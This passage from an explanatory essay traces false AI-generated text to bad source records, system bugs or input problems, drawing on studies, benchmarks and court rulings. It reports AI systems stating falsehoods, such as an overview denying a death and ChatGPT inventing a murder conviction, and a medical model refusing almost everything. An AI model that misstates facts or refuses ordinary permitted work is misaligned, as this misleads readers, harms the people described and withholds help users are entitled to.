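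- Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview found no record of it. The page it linked to listed Ma among the members. This was a system bug, because the page was right.

None of these famous examples is clearly a data error, probably because a plausible false page leads to an ordinary-looking answer that nobody shares as a joke.

The article also reports a count by Oumi, an AI company, which tested Google's overviews on 4,326 questions in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had changed the underlying model. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Combining the two gives the following:

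| Overview | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| True and fully supported by the linked pages | 54% | 40% |
| True but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| False | 15% | 9% |

Overviews became more accurate, but fewer of them gave readers a way to check the answers. The count of false answers does not distinguish those that repeated a wrong page from those that misread a correct one.

Google objected that the test, SimpleQA, contains wrong answers, which would mean that some of the reported errors were not errors. The Decoder adds that OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one model had failed, so ordinary searches should produce fewer errors. Oumi also used an AI system to check the answers, and that system can make mistakes.

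*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 98,020 claims from March and April 2026 and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. This is more consistent with Oumi's 56% than it seems, because an answer with many claims has many chances to include an unsupported one. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, an answer with seven claims would have a 56% chance of containing at least one. The audit also found that a source's quality had little bearing on whether the overview represented it correctly. Bad sources and misread sources would therefore need separate fixes.

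A study by European public broadcasters reported major accuracy problems in 20% of AI assistants' answers about the news (EBU, 2025). These problems include both invented details, which no source supports, and outdated information, which may have come from an old page.

Chatbots do better when the false claim is in the question. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which the broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard put 30 questions based on false stories to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots mostly rejected the falsehoods. The AI summaries above search results did worse, according to *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026). These falsehoods were well publicised, though, and a wrong date on an obscure page would be much harder to detect.

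### Five ways to handle a suspected error

When a document conflicts with what a model has learned, the designer of the system has to decide what the model should do. The discharge note that recommends cold milk could lead to any of these:

| Choice | What the patient's summary would contain |
|---|---|
| Repeat | "Drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms." |
| Attribute | "The discharge note recommends cold milk." |
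| Flag the conflict | "The discharge note recommends cold milk, but this is not standard advice. Please check with your doctor." |
| Decline | "I can't summarise this advice because part of it may be unsafe." |
| Correct silently | The other advice, with no mention of milk |

Repeating the document is predictable, and it is the right choice when the document is correct and the model is not. A company that updates its returns policy needs its chatbot to use the new rules immediately, however many copies of the old ones the model saw in training. But when the document is wrong, readers get the error with no sign of where it came from. The company may also be responsible for it. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false answers in its AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

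Attribution can keep a sentence true when the document is wrong. "The discharge note recommends cold milk" is true even though the recommendation is bad. Attribution also tells readers where to check. It doesn't require the model to detect the error, so it works for last night's score, which the model can't know from training, as well as for Mozart's birthplace, which it can. But even with the attribution, many readers will assume that a recommendation in a discharge note is correct.

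The attribution can also be wrong. EBU found serious sourcing problems in 31% of assistants' answers, and the full report by EBU and BBC mentions cases in which an assistant attributed a false claim to a publisher that had not made it. In an earlier Tow Center test, eight AI search tools gave wrong answers more than 60% of the time when asked to identify news articles, according to Fortune (2025). Luo and colleagues found that models distinguished their own additions from the document's content less clearly when the document was more formal, and readers are most likely to trust formal documents.

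Flagging gives the reader both the document's claim and a reason to doubt it, and it gives the record's owner a chance to correct it. The main drawback is false alarms. When Kochelka and colleagues asked models which of their records were false, Kimi K3 wrongly rejected 44% of the true ones. If 2% of a hospital's 10,000 records were false, a model with that error rate would raise about 4,300 false alarms. Even if it caught all 200 false records, fewer than one warning in 20 would be justified, and the staff would soon ignore the warnings. The records in the study concerned obscure local facts, so a model should do better on common medical advice, but a designer would have to measure this first.

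Declining makes sense when an error could do serious harm and a person is available to take over. As the medical model that refused almost everything showed, it is a poor default because it also withholds the correct parts of the document. A refusal is more useful if the model identifies the suspect statement and suggests what to do next. Instructing a model to decline may not work. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* found that this approach failed in small RAG models when the context was misleading.

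Silent correction produces the best text when the model is right, and readers who only want the answer may prefer it. But nobody learns that the record is wrong, so other programs and people will keep using it. If the model is wrong, readers cannot tell that the document was right. Google's AI Overviews may already have made this kind of mistake. After the wrestler Hulk Hogan died, a man in Toronto asked Google when it had happened. The overview's answer, directly above a news article about the death, was that there were no credible reports of it. The cause is unknown, but either old pages or old training data would explain the error.

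For most uses, attributing claims to the source document seems the best default, with a warning added when the model has strong grounds for one. A draft that an editor will check can include many warnings. A model summarizing a medical record should probably never correct it without saying so. A model answering a general search question has more freedom to correct errors, since the reader wants to know about the world rather than a particular page.

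### The cost of training for faithfulness

Developers often want models to follow documents more closely, because this reduces invented content, and the FaithEval benchmark rewards models for doing so. According to *aiXamine* (2025), FaithEval's 4,992 items include documents that lack the answer, contradict one another or contain a false premise. On items with a false premise, a model scores a point by following the document, "even when that context is flawed". *HalluLens* (2025) reports that models often lost these points by relying on common knowledge instead.

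A model that answered every such question truthfully would therefore fail this part of the test, while Luo and colleagues would count the same answers as successes. Training a model to raise its FaithEval score on false premises would teach it to repeat false documents. Song and colleagues' altered records could have a similar effect, since their models learned to put into words whatever the record contained. Neither study measured whether such training makes a model repeat more errors in practice, but successful training would probably have that side effect.

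Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the document is the wrong side of a conflict. Call this share *d*, counting only conflicts in which either the document or the learned answer is right. A model that always copies the document is right in a share 1 − *d* of them. In the ClashEval results, Claude Opus was right 90.1% of the time when the document was right and 58.5% of the time when it was wrong, which gives

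0.901(1 − *d*) + 0.585*d*.

Plain copying would have been as accurate as Claude Opus's attempts to choose when *d* was about 14%, and more accurate when *d* was lower. For GPT-4o, the break-even point was about 23%.

Suppose that 2% of documents are wrong, and that errors in documents and in learned answers are independent. On a specialised subject where 30% of the model's learned answers are wrong, the document is wrong in only about 5% of conflicts (*d*), so training the model to copy it would help. On a subject where only 1% of learned answers are wrong, *d* is about 67%, and copying would usually give the wrong answer when the two conflict. As models learn more, the document will be wrong in a growing share of conflicts on well-known subjects. Copying will remain better for private files and recent events, where a model has little or nothing to compare the document with.

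Models could be trained both to report a document's claim and to point out when it contradicts well-established knowledge. FaithEval already rewards a model for reporting a conflict between documents. A test could do the same for conflicts with established knowledge, giving full credit only to an answer that states the document's claim accurately, attributes it and points out the disagreement.

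## What changes once the cause is known?

The sentence "Mozart was born in Vienna" could come from any of the records below, and each needs a different repair. The record headed "Place" is true, because Mozart died in Vienna, but a generator could easily present Vienna as his birthplace.

| Input record | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace: Salzburg | System bug | Change the rule or code, or retrain or replace the model |
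| Birthplace: Vienna | Data error | Correct the value at the earliest stage that has it wrong |
| Place: Vienna | Input problem | Relabel the field as the place of death and add the birthplace |

### Repairing the wrong thing

Retraining a sound model because its records are wrong wastes the training and can make the output worse. Suppose 200 of 10,000 records are false and a model copies every record faithfully, producing 200 false texts. The developer mistakes these for bugs in the model and trains it to write the true value instead. If the model then corrects half of the 200 false records but also changes 2% of the 9,800 true ones, the number of false texts rises from 200 to 296. In this example, the training helps only if the model changes fewer than about 1% of the true records, and it can't help with facts newer than the training data, such as last night's scores.

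A quicker patch is a special rule that prints "Salzburg" whenever the subject is Mozart. This corrects the sentence, but every other program that uses the record still gets "Vienna". When a fact can change, the patch may later become a bug. If a programmer hard-codes a club's stadium because the supplier has it wrong, the program will keep printing that stadium after the club moves, even if the supplier's data are right by then. A safer override applies only while the supplier still sends the known wrong value.

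Correcting the published text is often urgent, but the error will recur until someone also corrects the record. In the invented football season, the striker had scored 12 goals in ten matches, but the data showed only 10. An editor could fix the match report in minutes, and the following week's report would again give a total two goals too low. In a 38-match season, up to 28 more reports could need the same correction.

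People can also edit a correct record until the generated text is right. If a program reads the wrong column, moving the numbers into that column fixes the sentence but gives false data to everyone else who uses the table.

Buying a stronger model is a mistake when the problem is in the input. The 1996 election table was missing the winner's 90%, and a stronger model could not have supplied it, so someone had to add it to the table.

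### Checks before the text is written

The Tow Center's guide for news organisations describes a checklist that Tom Kent drew up from the AP's project to automate earnings reports. The checklist begins with the source data, which a publisher must have the right to use and must know to be accurate. The guide recommends that a program or an editor verify the data. It describes figures from governments and companies as more reliable than scores typed in by coaches or parents, though government data can be wrong too. It also warns that the structure of the data may change, a common problem for programs that copy data from websites.

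Each of these checks can run before the generator writes anything:

| Check | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Structure: are all the expected fields there? | A website has renamed its "goals" column | A wrong number in the right column |
| Range: is the value possible? | A player's height of 18 cm | A height of 189 cm typed for 198 |
| Date: does the time of the event make sense? | An earthquake eight years in the future | A false earthquake with a plausible time |
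| Totals: do the parts add up? | Three goals listed beside a 3-2 score | Two candidates' votes swapped |
| Second supplier: do two sources agree? | A score that only one of them mistyped | A mistake that both copied from the same place |

Range checks are weakest against small errors, like the off-by-one conflicts that Semnani and colleagues found in Wikipedia. An error of that size passes any sensible range check unless the true value is at the limit. A narrower range catches more errors, but it also blocks surprising true values, which are often the newsworthy ones.

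The date check that Quakebot lacked is easy to add, but a recent date does not show that a value is current. If a supplier puts the day's date on its whole file every morning, an address that has been wrong for five years will pass the check.

A totals check misses errors in individual values when those errors add up to zero. Swapping the votes of the two leading candidates in the 1996 election, 134,996 and 11,306, would leave their combined total at 146,302 but show the wrong candidate as the winner. Percentages stored in another column would expose the swap, unless a program had calculated them from the swapped votes.

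Comparing the value with a second supplier's is the only check in the table that provides outside evidence about the value itself. It is also the most expensive check, and it may add little if the suppliers share their data, as American property brokers often do.

A publisher must also decide what happens when a record fails a check. The simplest option is to hold the story for an editor. The AP publishes 3,000 earnings stories a quarter, so a check that wrongly stopped 2% of good records would hold about 60 stories. That is roughly one per working day, although companies tend to report in the same few weeks. A program could instead leave out the doubtful claims. For example, if the list of goals conflicts with the final score, it could publish the score without the scorers, provided the score comes from the more reliable source.

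Kent recommended that editors read every story at first and move to spot checks once errors are rare enough. The Tow Center points out that this safeguard can fail too, as it did with Quakebot. An editor who sees only the finished text can catch an implausible value but not a wrong one that looks plausible. The editor's screen should therefore show the record, any failed checks and the second source beside the draft.

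### Why so few studies record causes

A developer needs to know which causes are common to choose which checks to build, but this information is rare in published research on text generation. Van Miltenburg and colleagues set out to classify the errors that systems make, but too few papers described any. They instead counted how many papers described errors at three conferences held five years apart.

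| Conference year | Papers that could have analysed errors | Mentioned any errors | Included an error analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| 2015 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 2020 | 35 | 19 | 4 |
| Total | 71 | 29 | 5 |

Seventy-one papers could have included an error analysis because one of their main contributions was a system that produces text. Only 7% of them identified the errors in the output, sorted them into categories and reported how common each category was, and 42 mentioned no errors at all. The share with such an analysis rose from 0% to 11% over the decade, but the numbers are small and predate today's language models, so they are poor evidence about current practice.

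The researchers blame a lack of space and time, and how easily papers are accepted without an error analysis. They praise the 2018 COLING conference, which asked reviewers about error analysis and gave a prize for the best analysis.

This neglect leaves causes unknown because finding a cause requires a particular false sentence to trace, and a paper that reports only an average score doesn't provide one. Similar averages can also hide different faults. In a competition to generate restaurant descriptions, systems with similar human ratings behaved very differently.

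Even a full error analysis, as van Miltenburg and colleagues define it, would not record the cause of an error. They write that system and data problems "should be dealt with" but consider them outside the scope of error analysis, because their categories describe only the text.

That is a good reason to keep causes out of the error categories, but not to leave them out of the study. An extra column for the record's value would capture most causes. Suppose two systems each produce 20 wrong numbers, the first by misreading true records and the second by copying false ones. Without the column, their published error tables would be identical, although the first system needs new code and the second needs a new data supplier.

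Some causes would remain undecided, especially when a trained model is involved or nobody saved the original input. The column should allow "unknown" so that annotators don't have to guess.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues come close to proposing this. For follow-up work, they encourage researchers to examine input and output together so that errors in the input "can be identified as such". One of their examples is a record that nobody has updated since a new president took office.

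Later studies have recorded part of the cause. Sundararajan and colleagues linked errors to gaps in tables and to their layout, and Joren sorted errors by whether the documents contained enough information for an answer. Neither scheme was designed to find records that are complete and clear but false.

### How a correction has to travel

The next update may undo a correction made in only one database. Proximus, a Belgian telecoms company, publishes telephone directories using details that other phone companies send it. A customer of Telenet, one of those companies, asked Proximus not to list their details, and Proximus marked the entry as private. Telenet's next update arrived without the mark. Proximus's software loaded it automatically, and the details became public again.

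The Belgian data protection authority fined Proximus €20,000. The company appealed, and the Belgian court asked the EU's highest court to interpret the law. The press release *The controller of personal data is required to take reasonable steps* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022) reports the ruling that a company in Proximus's position must inform the supplier that sent the details, so that the supplier changes its own list. The company must also inform the directories it sent the details to, and take reasonable steps to inform search engines.

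The customer's details were true, so this was not a data error. But a corrected score or birthplace could revert in the same way if the supplier kept sending the old value.

The *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), or GDPR, gives living people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed. This right covers data errors and some input problems. Article 19, *Notification obligation regarding rectification or erasure of personal data*, requires an organisation that makes such a correction to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

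Article 19 of the GDPR covers only recipients, who are further down the chain. The law firm Arthur Cox notes in *Withdrawal of consent* that the Proximus ruling went further by relying on the regulation's general obligations. For a data error, informing the supplier matters most, because the supplier's copy will otherwise reintroduce the error.

Mozart's birthplace, a club's league points and a company's earnings fall outside these rules, but the same approach makes sense for them. A publisher that has saved its input records can find every text that used the wrong value, regenerate each one from the corrected record and compare the facts. Restoring the two missing goals to the football log would completely change the match report, but an article that mentioned only the striker's first goal could stay as it was. The correction notice should give both the old and new values so that anyone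 who copied the old one can recognise it.

Corrections can get lost at every handover. If three organisations in a row each pass on 90% of the corrections they receive, only 73% reach the end of the chain. Even court-ordered changes can be delayed. According to heise online's *Judicial pose*, a document was still in Germany's shared online register of companies eight months after the Federal Court of Justice ordered its removal, because the local registration court had no technical means of removing it.

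### When there is no field to correct

A trained language model has no database field for someone's date of birth. In April 2024 the privacy organisation noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong birth date for a public figure. Christakis notes in *AI Hallucinations and the GDPR* that the figure was presumably noyb's founder, Max Schrems. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, only block it for certain prompts.

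The GDPR's accuracy principle requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but a European taskforce found that such warnings do not satisfy the principle, according to Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024). GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* reports that the taskforce also noted that OpenAI suggests erasure to people when correction is not technically feasible. Erasure would stop ChatGPT from giving the false answer, but it would not supply the correct one.

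The taskforce distinguished input from output, using "input" to mean users' prompts, according to Mondaq's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*. The distinction therefore does not separate false records from invented statements.

In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint, this time in Norway. A man had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it falsely answered that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children, though it gave his home town and the number and sex of his children correctly. ChatGPT has since begun to search the web when users ask about people, and noyb accepts that the false story has stopped. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* quotes OpenAI's reply that the complaint concerned a version without this search function.

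Web search gave the model an input record where it had none. This corrected the answer, but the model may still have the same fault, and the story might return if search were off or found nothing. Search also makes data errors possible, because the model may now accurately repeat false claims from a web page about someone.

### Who answers for a false text?

Software cannot be legally liable. The Tow Center's guide places liability with either the publisher or the person who made a mistake entering the data. German courts have applied similar ideas in several cases.

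One case was against a data supplier. 2B Advice's *Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court* (2024) describes a man who objected to a negative entry that a debt collector had reported to the credit agency Schufa. The amount included reminder fees and other charges whose legal basis was disputed. He asked for at least €5,000. At first instance, a court in Kiel awarded him €500 and ordered the debt collector to withdraw the entry. The order made the company that sent the value responsible for correcting it, which is appropriate for a data error.

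*Legal monitoring Q4/2024* describes another Kiel case, from February 2024, against a business information portal that published facts extracted by software from official notices. The software had wrongly reported that a company lacked assets. The portal argued that it had played no part in an automatic process, but the court held it directly responsible because it had chosen to use wrongly programmed software.

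In May 2026 a higher court in Hamm ruled against a beauty company whose chatbot had described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither has a specialist qualification. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the company would have been responsible even if the chatbot had received only correct data. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, this is because the company could steer the answers through instructions and a keyword filter. The ruling was open to appeal as of June 2026. It concerned unfair competition, but MME (2026) suggests the same principle could make companies responsible under the GDPR for false statements about people.

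The Hamm court's reasoning does not depend on where the false information came from, so it would probably also cover a chatbot that accurately repeated a false staff list.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The judgment against Google over its AI Overviews, LG München I (2026), deals more directly with sources. In January 2026, overviews linked two German publishing companies with subscription traps and other dishonest practices. The first source they cited, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publishers. The overviews had apparently merged separate companies, so this was a system bug.

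The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse one of the publishers with the dubious business. On 28 May the court issued a preliminary injunction against most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

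Google argued that users could see the links and check the sources themselves. The court replied that a company does not escape liability for a statement it publishes just because readers can check it. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the main arguments: the overviews used their own words, they contained claims found in no source, and treating them as ordinary search results would have left the victims with no remedy. The affected publishers could not have sued the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the claims.

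If an overview faithfully repeated a false page, only part of the court's reasoning would apply. The overview would still use its own words and structure, but the court gave most weight to claims missing from the sources, and here the source would contain the false claim. The victim could also take action against the owner of the page, which would be the better way to stop other systems from copying it.

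The court expected Google, once notified, to compare the overview with the pages behind it, which would have exposed the mix-up of companies. To find a data error in the pages themselves, someone handling a complaint would also have to check them against an external reference.

German courts disagree on whether a search overview is the search engine's own statement. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) contrasts the Munich judgment with a Berlin decision issued four days later in a trademark and unfair competition dispute. The Berlin court held that users understand such overviews as summaries of other people's websites and declined to treat them as the search engine's own commercial statements. If courts extended that view to false claims about companies, responsibility for faithful but false overviews would shift towards the owners of the summarized pages.

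The cause matters more when the companies involved divide the cost. A publisher that has paid for a false report may try to recover the money from its data supplier, if their contract allows it. It would need the saved input record to show that the value was already false when the data arrived. If the saved record has the right value, the supplier is not at fault, and the publisher has to look for the error in its own software or its developer's.
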